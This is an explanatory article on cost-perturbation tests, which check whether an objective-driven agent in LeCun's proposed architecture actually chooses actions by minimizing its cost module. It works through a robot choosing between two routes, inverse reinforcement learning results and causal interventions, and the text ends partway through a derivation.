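# Cost-perturbation tests: checking whether an agent's behavior is driven by its cost module

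## What is a cost module, and what does it mean for it to drive behavior?

A cost-perturbation test is an experiment on an artificial agent that has a separate part for scoring outcomes, called the cost module. This module assigns a number to the agent's current state, or to a state the agent predicts, and lower numbers are better. An experimenter changes the scoring, for instance by deleting the penalty for getting wet, and checks whether the agent's behavior changes as minimizing the new score would require. The test is meant to determine whether the cost module drives the agent's actions or whether something else inside the agent produces the same actions.

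Control engineers have long used machines that predict the results of candidate actions and choose the cheapest. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, traces the practice to the 1950s and proposes a far more ambitious version of it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, posted this position paper on the review site OpenReview in June 2022 (version 0.9.2). He describes an agent that would learn how the world works mostly by observation, and whose behavior would come from objectives inside the agent instead of hard-wired programs or outside rewards. The design has six modules:

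- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals.
- The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
- The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's level of "discomfort".
- The actor proposes sequences of actions, searches for a cheap one and sends actions to the motors. The part of it that does the searching is a planner.
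- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

Nobody has built LeCun's full design. Meta AI's 2022 preview, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists training the cost module's learned part and building the configurator among the open problems, and LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal. Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, adds that LeCun's paper never spells out how to write the fixed part of the cost. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun still presented the architecture as a long-term vision. Smaller planners of the same family exist. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), recent ones search for actions that minimize the distance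 between a predicted state and a goal state. That distance is their whole cost, whereas the cost in LeCun's design has several weighted terms.

### What the cost module computes

In LeCun's paper the cost of a state s is the sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed function that training never alters. It scores a state directly. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, and low energy reserves, along with terms that push the robot to stand up, explore, or seek human company. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which estimates how much intrinsic cost is still to come from a state. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

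IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets the agent focus on different subgoals at different times. This is in slight tension with LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification. The two are consistent if the individual terms stay fixed and only their relative weights change. LeCun seems to want little more change than that, since he warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. In a cost-perturbation test, the experimenter deliberately breaks the ban on outside modification by changing something that the agent cannot change in normal operation.

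Suppose a robot stands at a fork where both branches lead to the same charging dock. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one wet patch, at the third step. The long route takes 7 steps and is dry throughout. The intrinsic cost has two terms, 1 for each step and w = 5 for each wet patch, and the critic contributes nothing for now. The states along the short route therefore cost 1, 1, 6 and 1, for a total of 9. The long route costs 7, so a robot that minimizes total cost takes it.

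Some later versions of the design also include a term for reaching the goal. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) splits the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which penalize unsafe states anywhere along the way. Both routes end at the dock, so a task objective would add the same amount to each total and would not change which is lower. The wet-patch penalty acts as a guardrail objective.

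### How the agent plans

LeCun calls the planning procedure Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", the slow and deliberate kind of thinking. One cycle runs as follows, with the robot at the fork:

1. Perception turns the camera image into a state s[0], "at the fork, both routes open". The cost module scores this state and memory keeps the score.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, say the four steps of the short route.
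3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time, by the rule s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where a[t] is the action at step t. The third predicted state has a wet floor.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores to get the cost of the whole plan: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where T is the number of steps. Here F = 9.
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower F and tries again from step 2. It finds the long route, with F = 7.
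6. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, or the first few, and no more.
7. Memory stores the new states and their costs, and the cycle starts over from wherever the robot now is.

The last two steps keep the plan provisional. One step down the long route, the robot compares the 6 steps that remain with turning back, which would cost 10 (1 to return to the fork and 9 for the short route), and it continues. If the world or the cost changed in the meantime, the next cycle would use the new facts.

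How the actor finds a better sequence in step 5 depends on the problem. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so one can calculate how a slight change in an action would alter the final cost. The actor can then adjust the whole sequence bit by bit to lower F. A discrete choice, such as left or right, can't be adjusted this way, so the actor would use a method such as tree search or dynamic programming to compare the options. LeCun concedes that the optimization may be very difficult in practice, so the actor may well miss the lowest-cost plan.

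Engineers call this cycle model-predictive control. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say the key difference from the traditional form is that the agent learns its world model. They also contrast the design with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward (a cost with the sign reversed). In reinforcement learning the reward usually comes from the environment and the agent has to act to find out what it will be, whereas in LeCun's design the agent can compute the cost of an outcome it has only imagined. This also makes a cost-perturbation test easier to run, because the cost function is a component inside the agent, with weights that an experimenter can find and edit.

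### What the critic adds

Looking seven steps ahead takes much more computation in almost any other environment than it does in a corridor. LeCun uses the critic to predict long-term outcomes without running the world model all the way to them, and to let the configurator set the agent a subgoal through a learned cost.

Suppose the robot can predict only two steps ahead. Both routes then have a predicted cost of 2, because the wet patch is at the third step of the short route. A well-trained critic estimates the cost of the remaining steps, which is 7 on the short route (6 for the wet patch and 1 for the final step) and 5 on the long route. Adding these estimates gives totals of 9 and 7 again, so the robot correctly chooses the long route even though its prediction doesn't reach the wet patch.

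The sum here includes the critic's estimate only once, at the last predicted state, as planners in reinforcement learning commonly do. LeCun's formula for F, taken literally, adds the critic's output at every state, so it would count the same future puddle several times. The paper is a sketch, and an implementation would have to specify when to add the critic's estimate.

The critic learns from the agent's own records. During planning, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into memory: a time τ, the state s at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. The state may be one the robot really visited or one the world model imagined. In training, the critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost recorded some interval δ later, and adjusts its parameters to shrink the squared error

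‖IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

This simplest version trains the critic to predict the cost at one later moment. To produce the 7 and the 5 in the example, the critic would need to predict a running total. LeCun mentions richer schemes, including estimates that give less weight to more distant future costs. All of these schemes train the critic on costs that the intrinsic module computed in the past. If someone edits the wet-patch charge, the intrinsic cost changes at once, but the critic's estimates still reflect the old charge until it has trained on new records. This lag can make the test give a wrong verdict.

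### Acting without planning

Mode-2 is slow, and LeCun gives the agent a single world model that can serve only one demanding task at a time. He therefore adds a reactive mode, Mode-1, by analogy with Kahneman's fast and automatic "System 1". In Mode-1 a policy, which is a network inside the actor, maps the state straight to an action:

a[0] = A(s[0])

The robot doesn't propose actions, predict their outcomes or compare total costs, and neither the world model nor the cost module affects which action it chooses. The cost module still runs, scoring the current state and storing the result in memory. An engineer watching its output would see the numbers rise and fall sensibly as the robot moved, even though no action depended on them at that moment.

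The agent first plans in Mode-2 and finds a good sequence of actions. Training then adjusts the policy so that its output in each state is closer to the action the planner chose there. LeCun describes the result as amortized inference, where the agent does the search during training and the policy can then produce an approximate answer in one pass. He compares it to compiling a skill. An agent could have many such policies, each for its own set of tasks. After enough trips to the dock, the robot turns onto the long route when it sees the fork and no longer adds up 9 and 7 first.

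A trained policy's output can also serve as the planner's starting point, which shortens the search. The agent may therefore be using the policy's output directly, searching from scratch, or searching from the policy's output, and its movements look much the same in all three cases.

### Three meanings of "drives"

LeCun titles one section of the 2022 paper "The Cost Module as the Driver of Behavior", and later writes that this module drives what the agent does "by searching for optimal actions". That description conflates two modules, since in his design the actor searches and the cost module only scores. Saying that the cost module drives behavior could also mean at least three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

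The weakest claim is that the cost shaped the agent's training. This is true of the compiled policy. The robot takes the long route because a planner once calculated that it cost 7 and the short route cost 9. Without the wet-patch charge, the policy would have learned to take the short route. But now that the policy is trained, the robot would still take the long route if someone disconnected the cost module.

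A different claim is that the cost affects the action now, so that altering it would alter what the agent does. This can be true of an agent that does no minimizing at all. For example, a robot might follow a fixed rule of previewing the short route and taking the long one if any state on the short route costs more than 5. The wet state costs 6, so the robot goes the long way. If an experimenter removes the wet-patch charge, no state costs more than 1 and the robot switches to the short route, just as a planner would (4 against 7). Its behavior therefore depends on the cost. If the experimenter instead keeps the wet-patch charge at 5 and triples the charge per step, the short route costs 12 + 5 = 17 and the long one 21, so a planner would switch to the short route. The robot stays on the long one because the wet state now costs 8, and its rule checks the cost of individual states rather than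 the total for each route.

The strongest claim is that the agent searches for whatever minimizes the cost, even a cost it has never had before. If a new cost C′ replaces C while perception and the world model stay the same, the agent will look for the plan with the lowest total under C′. If C′ gave a large bonus for wet floors, the robot should head for the puddle. This claim implies present influence, at least for edits large enough to change which plan is cheapest. It implies nothing about training, because a working planner would also minimize a newly installed cost that no part of the agent has learned from. The claim also allows the planner to miss the best plan occasionally, though such misses make the evidence noisier.

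LeCun's reasons for the design rest on the claim about search. He compares several ways of specifying what an agent does, including programming the behavior, training a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, and giving the agent an objective to minimize. He prefers an objective to programmed behavior because it is easier to engineer and more robust. Unforeseen conditions can invalidate a programmed behavior, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. His later description of such systems as controllable and safe "by design" also relies on this ability to find another way. A compiled policy has it only where its training happens to carry over, and the robot with the alarm rule has it only in small part. Yet at the fork, with every charge at its original value, the policy, the alarm rule and the planner all send the robot along the same seven dry steps.

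## Why is watching the agent not enough?

Robots with very different internals can make the same choice at the fork. The five robots below share the cost module described above, with a charge of 1 for each step and w = 5 for the wet patch.

- The full planner predicts both routes to the end, gets totals of 9 and 7, and takes the long one.
- The stored policy is the compiled Mode-1 network, which learned to copy a planner while w was 5.
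- The weight-reading policy is also a network that answers in one pass, but it takes the current value of w as an input along with the view. It learned from planners with many values of w, and for w = 5 its output is "long".
- The filtered planner adds up costs correctly, but the part that proposes actions never suggests a route with a wet patch. At this fork the planner therefore receives a single proposal, the long route, and picks it.
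- The short-horizon planner is the robot that predicts only two steps and relies on a critic for the rest. Its critic learned its estimates at w = 5.

All five robots drive the same seven dry steps on every trip. An engineer reading the logs would find that every trip matches what the cost module recommends. This is passive behavioral agreement, meaning that the behavior fits the cost, but nobody has changed anything in the agent to see whether it still would. Because all five robots show this agreement, it can't help the engineer distinguish between them.

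Even if the engineer knows that the robot is a full planner, she learns little about its cost from the agreement. The short route costs 4 + w and the long one costs 7, so the planner takes the long route whenever w exceeds 3. A robot with w = 3.1 and a robot with w = 5,000 both take it. To get the threshold of 3, the engineer also has to know that the charge per step is 1. If it is k instead, the planner takes the long route whenever w exceeds 3k, so its choice constrains only the ratio of w to k.

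### Many costs fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They assume that the observer knows the environment and that the agent acts optimally in it. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and costs or rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016) give in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but rewritten for a cost, the condition is

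(P_π − P_a) V ≤ 0 for every action a, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ C

Here C lists the cost of each state, and V lists the total discounted cost from each state onward if the agent follows its observed policy π. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of each next state under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition is that in every state, the average total cost from the next state onward is no higher under the observed action than under any other action. Without discounting, the robot's inequality 7 ≤ 4 + w has this form.

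Many possible costs usually satisfy inequalities like these. A cost that is the same in every state always does, because every policy is optimal when the agent's actions don't affect its cost. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but that reward may not be the true one.

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An agent that always takes a best action reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. Its policy is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions optimal. A noisy agent gives more away. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes takes inferior actions, with a probability that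 falls exponentially as they get worse. At the fork, it would take the short route with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(w − 3)))

where a larger β means less noise. With β = 1, the robot would go short on about 12% of trips if w were 5 and on about 27% if w were 4, so an observer who knew β could work out w. An observer who didn't know β could not, because β = 2 and w = 4 also give 12%.

Knowing β still doesn't settle which states the agent avoids. One change that Skalse and colleagues prove undetectable is potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with

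R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Suppose an engineer moves the robot's charge of 5 from the puddle to the entrance of the short corridor, with a refund if the robot turns back before the puddle. The short route now costs 6 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is still 9. Ignoring discounting, the robot would make the same choices with the same frequencies, and nobody could tell from them whether the cost penalizes water or the corridor. A reward can also shift between the possible outcomes of a single action, as long as the average for that action stays the same. These theorems assume finite environments, unlimited data and an observer who knows which kind of planner produced the behavior. Skalse and colleagues concede that real data are unlikely to meet the last of these assumptions perfectly.

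### Watching in many environments

The engineer could watch the robot at several more forks, where the dry route is longer than the wet one by different amounts. A full planner accepts a detour of d extra steps if w exceeds d, so one that accepts 4 extra steps and refuses 6 must have a w between 4 and 6.

Amin and Singh prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state. Watching the agent in a few well-chosen environments is then enough to determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Their agent acts forever, so the constant adds the same amount to every plan. The robot's trip ends at the dock, so a constant could change which route is better. Adding 1 to every step adds 4 to the short route and 7 to the long one.

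Watching a noisy agent in one environment, with one discount factor, also does not determine its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one unknown per state, corresponding to the state's long-run value, which can be anything. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, fixes the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also requires at least two sufficiently different environments, and lists among its limitations that people do not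 follow this idealized model of choice.

Watching the agent in more situations narrows down the cost and can expose some of the five robots. The filtered planner would accept a dry detour of 50 steps, which a full planner with w = 5 would refuse. But a stored policy that learned from a planner on all of these forks would accept 4 extra steps and refuse 6, just as the planner did. The engineer would infer that w is about 5, which is correct for the planner that the policy copied but doesn't show whether the robot uses w for anything now. The theorems can't settle this. They take the agent's policy as data and assume that a certain kind of optimizer produced it, so a perfect copy of the policy leads to the same inferred cost.

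A sufficiently unusual fork might cause a mistake by either the stored policy or a planner whose world model had not been trained on anything like it, so the mistake alone would not show which one made it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the agent's way of planning as a second unknown. It defines a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can explain any policy π if it is paired with a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The paper calls this the indifferent planner, and the stored policy is an example. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also gives a pair that fits, so the robot's behavior is consistent with a reward for water and a planner that always picks the worst route.

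Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner paired with a reward of zero is close to the shortest description that fits, and that reversing the signs of a pair leaves it about as simple as the original. They also argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated. Their observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly but assumes nothing about the planner. The simplicity results also require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

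Nobody can look up a person's rewards, but an engineer can open the robot's cost module and read that w = 5, so R is known. The engineer still doesn't know p, which turns the cost into a route. The full planner and the stored policy both return the long route for this cost, but they would return different routes for another. As long as the cost stays fixed, watching the robot shows the output of p for only one input, however many forks the engineer builds.

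A capable agent's behavior also doesn't reveal which parts it has. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a limited failure rate, an algorithm can recover an approximate world model from its policy. The theorem covers finite, fully observed environments with fixed dynamics, in which every state is reachable from every other. It holds for any agent architecture, so recovering a world model this way doesn't show that the agent has a separate module for one or that a planner consults it. Watching the agent isn't enough to run the algorithm either, because the algorithm works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and estimating transition probabilities from its choices.

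### What an intervention adds

To find out what p returns for another cost, an experimenter has to supply one. Let A be 1 if the robot takes the long route and 0 if it takes the short one. The effect of changing the cost from c to c′ is

E[A | do(C = c′)] − E[A | do(C = c)]

where E is the average over repeated trips, here the share of trips on the long route. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that the experimenter sets the cost function and leaves the rest of the agent as it was. When there are more than two possible actions, the same comparison applies to the probability of each one.

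Comparing robots with different costs can give a different result from changing the cost in one robot. Suppose a factory trains half its stored-policy robots at w = 5 and half at w = 1. At w = 1 the short route costs only 5, so those robots learn to take it. Across the fleet, cost and behavior match perfectly, and E[A | C = 1] − E[A | C = 5] is −1. Yet if an engineer changes w from 5 to 1 in a robot already trained at w = 5, it still takes the long route, so the effect of the intervention is 0. Cost and behavior matched across the fleet because the factory's choice of w determined both the number in the cost module and what the policy learned. In a full planner, the same edit has an effect of −1.

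An effect of 0 doesn't always mean the cost is unused. Changing w from 5 to 4 leaves even the full planner on the long route, because w is still above 3.

This kind of intervention can test for necessity and control. A cost term is necessary for a behavior if removing the term changes the behavior. The cost has control if changing it makes the agent take the lowest-cost action under the new cost. Testing for control takes more work, because the experimenter has to calculate that action beforehand and compare it with what the agent does. If the robot stalled at the fork after losing its wet-patch charge, the charge would count as necessary for the long route, but the test would not show control, because stalling is not the lowest-cost action under the remaining cost.

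The robot with the alarm rule shows necessity without control, since removing the wet-patch charge redirects it but tripling the charge per step does not. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a full planner's cost module also charges 5 for wheel slip at the wet patch. With the wet-patch charge removed, the short route still costs 9, so the robot still takes the long route. The removed charge was not necessary at this fork, yet the robot took the lowest-cost route under the new costs. To demonstrate control, the experimenter would need to change the costs so that a different route has the lowest total.

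Necessity is evidence that the cost affects the action now. Control is evidence for the stronger claim that the agent searches for whatever minimizes its cost. The strength of that evidence depends on which costs the experimenter tries. For example, a policy that reads the weights w may follow new values of w without any search.

### When does adapting count?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy" if their actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The rock could wrongly count as an agent under a definition based only on what a system actually does.

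To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on a given occasion, such as an action or a payoff. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with cheese on one side:

- D is the mouse's choice of left or right. Its mechanism is the mouse's decision rule.
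- X is where the mouse ends up. The floor is icy, and the mechanism of X is the probability, 0.75, that the mouse goes the way it chose instead of slipping the other way.
- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Its mechanism is the probability, 0.9, that the cheese is on the right.

Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse knows about the change, these probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. The mechanism of U therefore influences the mechanism of D. The mechanism of X does too, because a mouse that usually slipped the wrong way should choose the side less likely to have the cheese.

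Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from things that are only useful for reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. By contrast, its response to U doesn't depend on any further effect of U, so U is identified as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under several assumptions, including that agents optimize perfectly after every change and break ties in a fixed way.

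In these terms, a cost perturbation is an intervention on a mechanism. The experimenter changes the function that produces the cost, rather than overwriting its output on one trip. In the formula for the effect, C stands for this function.

The mouse has to become aware of a change before it can adapt, and Kenton and colleagues let it do so through learning. In the repeated version of the example, the experimenter keeps the new setting for many episodes and records the mouse's decision rule after it has finished learning. "Would adapt its policy" can therefore mean "would learn a different policy if trained again". Kenton and colleagues accordingly count the process of training a reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it is frozen. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but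 its designers would have built a different one had they known.

The stored-policy robot counts as adaptive only if the engineer retrains it after changing w. Retraining would show only that the cost shapes what the robot learns. To test whether the cost drives the running robot, the engineer has to change the cost after training, prevent further learning, and let the robot choose actions only by its normal means. A full planner can respond to the change under these conditions, because it chooses a new plan in every cycle.

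The result also depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor that picks whichever action a critic scores highest, while the critic tries to predict the true reward. If the diagram shows the two separately, the actor responds directly to the critic's scores and only indirectly to changes in the world. If one box stands for both, the pair looks like a single agent pursuing reward. The short-horizon planner has the same problem because its cost module contains both an intrinsic cost and a critic. With only one variable called "cost", the experimenter couldn't tell which of the two the robot responded to. The diagram therefore needs a variable for each, and the test report has to state which one the experimenter changed.

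## How is a cost edited, and what behavior should follow?

To test one of the robots, the engineer changes its cost and compares what it does next with a calculation she made beforehand. Changing a number such as w takes a moment. Most of the work lies in calculating what a planner would do with the new number, and in keeping the rest of the robot as it was. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the claim. For example: "The robot takes the long route because it searches for the plan with the lowest total cost, and that cost includes a charge of 5 for the wet patch." The engineer also writes down which result would count against it.
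2. Choose the edit, and decide which parts of the robot may learn afterwards. She lowers w from 5 to 2 and switches all learning off.
3. Compute the predicted behavior. With the new charge the short route costs 4 + 2 = 6 and the long one still costs 7, so a planner should take the short route.
4. Apply the edit and check that it took effect. She gives the cost module a stored state with a wet floor, and the output should be 3 instead of 6.
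5. Send the robot to the fork and record its route, as many times as the noise in its behavior requires.
6. Compare the result with controls, which are trips with the original cost and trips with an edit that should leave the best route unchanged.

In step 3 the engineer uses the robot's own world model, not the building's floor plan, because the claim is about what the robot searches for. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts two wet patches on the short route. At w = 2 the robot would get a total of 8 for that route and, given that prediction, correctly stay on the long one. An engineer who used the floor plan would blame the planner for an error in the world model.

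Step 4 guards against an edit that doesn't last. In LeCun's design, the configurator could reset w to 5 when it prepares the robot for the next trip, so the engineer has to hold the configurator's output fixed or edit the wet-patch term itself.

A similar procedure has been used to test self-driving cars. In *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) tested an industrial planner that lists possible short paths at every time step, scores each with a weighted cost and takes the one with the lowest cost. They multiplied each of six weights in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, and ran the resulting 42 planners through the same ten simulated traffic scenarios. For every weight, at least one alteration changed the car's path in at least one scenario. For four of the six, all related to acceleration or deceleration,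 at least one alteration also changed how close the car came to other objects, and at least one changed its peak acceleration.

Laurent and colleagues were testing the scenarios rather than the planner. They already knew that the planner minimized its cost, so a scenario in which no edit changed the path was too easy to keep. In one of the ten scenarios, the car drives straight ahead while another car passes in the opposite lane, and none of the 42 edits changed the car's path. If a weight has no effect in any scenario, either the scenarios are too weak or the weight never matters, and Laurent and colleagues point out that no general method can tell which. A cost-perturbation test avoids much of this ambiguity because the engineer works out before the trip whether the route should change.

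Laurent and colleagues counted any difference between two paths, whether or not it was the one the new weight should have produced. Changing the penalty for sharp curves, for example, altered the path in only one scenario, with a slowing car ahead and a fast one behind. They explain that a relaxed penalty let the car escape with a more sudden maneuver, but their results list a changed path only when the weight was increased tenfold, not when it was removed. Either the explanation or the listed result must be wrong, and a prediction written down beforehand would have exposed the mismatch.

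### Which edits to make

The engineer can change the size of a charge, remove it (an ablation), reverse its sign, swap it for a charge on something else, or add a new charge. Suppose two steps of the long route cross carpet, which has so far carried no extra charge. The full planner's totals are then as follows:

| Edit | Short route | Long route | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 5) | 9 | 7 | long |
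| Raise w to 8 | 12 | 7 | long |
| Lower w to 4 | 8 | 7 | long |
| Lower w to 2 | 6 | 7 | short |
| Remove the wet-patch charge (w = 0) | 4 | 7 | short |
| Reverse its sign (w = −5) | −1 | 7 | short |
| Move the charge of 5 from water to carpet | 4 | 17 | short |
| Keep w = 5 and add 2 per carpeted step | 9 | 11 | short |

Removing the wet-patch charge tests whether the long route depends on that charge. The other edits that favor the short route test more broadly whether the cost module controls the route, and some of them detect robots that the ablation misses. For instance, the weight-reading policy would probably respond correctly to any value of w in its training range. But it has no input for a charge on carpet, so it would stay on the long route when the engineer adds one. The full planner would switch because it adds up whatever the cost module returns.

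A new cost term can only score what the predicted states contain. In LeCun's design, the configurator primes perception to extract what is relevant to the current task. If it has primed the robot to look for water, the predicted states may leave out carpet, and the new term would then have no effect on even a perfect planner's choices. The engineer can check for this by running the long route through the world model and reading the new term's output. If the output is 0 at every step, the test can't begin.

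Reversing the sign of a cost term can make a plan optimal that nobody had considered. With w = −5, every step that ends on a wet floor costs 1 − 5 = −4, so a robot that is free to stay in the puddle does better there than at the dock. Over seven steps, it would spend two reaching the water and five in it, for a total of 2 − 20 = −18, compared with −1 for driving through. An engineer who had compared only the two routes would see the robot parked in the puddle and record a failure, although it had found the lowest-cost plan. Unless another term rewards reaching the dock, she has to search all possible plans again after such an edit.

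### What may learn after the edit

If the engineer freezes every learned part of the robot, a change of route shows that the cost affects the robot's actions now. Freezing these parts is also the right way to test the claim about search, provided the robot can predict far enough ahead. The short-horizon planner can't predict that far. When she removes the wet-patch charge from the robot's intrinsic cost, the frozen critic still includes it in its estimates. The totals remain 9 and 7, so the robot stays on the long route even though its planner works.

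She can then let the critic learn from the new cost while the policy and the world model stay frozen. The critic's estimate for the rest of the short route should fall to 2, making the totals 4 and 7. If the robot now switches, its planner does minimize the cost, but it relies on learned estimates for costs beyond its horizon. Before this training, she should run the edited cost module over the states in the robot's memory and replace the stored costs, which still include the old charge.

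When she retrains the whole robot, even the stored policy takes the short route, because it learns to copy a planner with the new cost. As with the mouse that relearns after each change, this tests only whether the cost shapes learning. A report that a robot "adapted to the new cost" therefore means little unless it lists which parts could learn.

When the edit happens matters even when nothing learns, because the planner replans after every step. Suppose w drops to 0 when the robot is one step down the long route. Continuing would cost 6 and turning back would cost 1 + 4 = 5, so the robot should turn around. If w drops to 0 one step later, continuing costs 5 and turning back costs 6, so the robot should continue. If w drops only to 2 after the first step, turning back costs 7 and continuing costs 6, so the robot should also continue. To test the choice at the fork, the engineer has to make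 the edit before the robot gets there.

### How large must the edit be?

At the fork, the short route has the lower cost when w falls below 3, so the full planner should switch to it. At exactly 3 the routes tie, and the theory makes no prediction.

The same reasoning works for any list of plans. As Laurent and colleagues observe, changing a weight adds some amount Δ to the cost of each plan. If Δ is the same for every plan, the ranking stays as it was. A planner moves from its current plan a to a rival b when

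Δ(a) − Δ(b) > J(b) − J(a)

where J is a plan's total cost before the edit. The right side is the lead that the current plan has over its rival, which is 2 at the fork. Lowering w by less than 2 cannot close it. Of the seven multipliers that Laurent and colleagues used, only 0 and 0.5 would redirect the robot (at half its value w is 2.5, and the short route costs 6.5). In their own experiment, multiplying by 0.9 or by 1.1 changed the car's path for one weight out of six, and multiplying by 0 or by 10 changed it for five out of six. Small edits that have no effect are thus what one should expect from a working planner.

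Sometimes the engineer knows only roughly how much an edit will change each plan's cost, for instance when she edits a critic. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition that covers this situation, although the paper alters the camera image, not the cost. The condition uses a bound on how much each plan's cost can change. If the current best plan leads every rival by more than the sum of its own bound and the rival's, the choice cannot change. For example, if the best plan leads by 2, an edit that moves each total by less than 1 cannot change the choice. If the lead is smaller than the sum, the choice may or may not change, and the engineer has to calculate the totals exactly.

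She can make one prediction without calculating any totals. Write a plan's cost as R(p) + wK(p), where K(p) is the number of wet patches on plan p and R(p) is everything else. Let p be the best plan for the weight w and p′ the best plan for the weight w′. Then

R(p) + wK(p) ≤ R(p′) + wK(p′)

R(p′) + w′K(p′) ≤ R(p) + w′K(p)

Adding the two lines and canceling R gives

(w′ − w)(K(p′) − K(p)) ≤ 0

Raising the penalty for driving through a puddle can't increase the number of puddles on the best plan. This holds in any building, whatever the other terms in the cost are, as long as the planner finds the best plan and considers the same plans before and after the edit. If a robot plans to drive through more puddles after the penalty rises, its planner is not minimizing the cost, or its search is failing. This rule is a much weaker test than a full prediction, since a robot that ignores the edit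 also satisfies it.

### Actions that vary by degrees

Many robots choose a speed or a steering angle instead of one of two routes, and a small edit should then change the action slightly. Suppose that the robot chooses a motor command u, and J(u, θ) is the predicted cost when some weight has the value θ. At the best command u*, the cost is level:

∂J/∂u = 0 at u = u*(θ)

This remains true when θ changes, because the planner moves to the new minimum. The derivative of ∂J/∂u with respect to θ must therefore be 0 along the way. The weight affects ∂J/∂u directly and also through the change in u*, so the chain rule gives

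∂²J/∂u∂θ + (∂²J/∂u²)(du*/dθ) = 0

and therefore

du*/dθ = −(∂²J/∂u²)⁻¹ ∂²J/∂u∂θ

The factor ∂²J/∂u∂θ measures how much the edit changes the slope of the cost with respect to the command. The factor ∂²J/∂u² measures the curvature of the cost around its minimum, and greater curvature means a smaller response.

*On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (Gould, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) derives this formula for a single command and for a list of n commands, such as a whole plan. For a list, ∂²J/∂u² is an n × n matrix. Inverting it takes the most computation, but the engineer needs to do this only once and can then predict the response to an edit of any weight.

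As a check, take J = (u − g)² + θu². Here g is the command that would give the ideal speed, and θu² is a charge for motor effort. Setting ∂J/∂u = 2(u − g) + 2θu to 0 gives u* = g/(1 + θ). The second derivatives are ∂²J/∂u² = 2 + 2θ and ∂²J/∂u∂θ = 2u, so the formula gives

du*/dθ = −2u*/(2 + 2θ) = −g/(1 + θ)²

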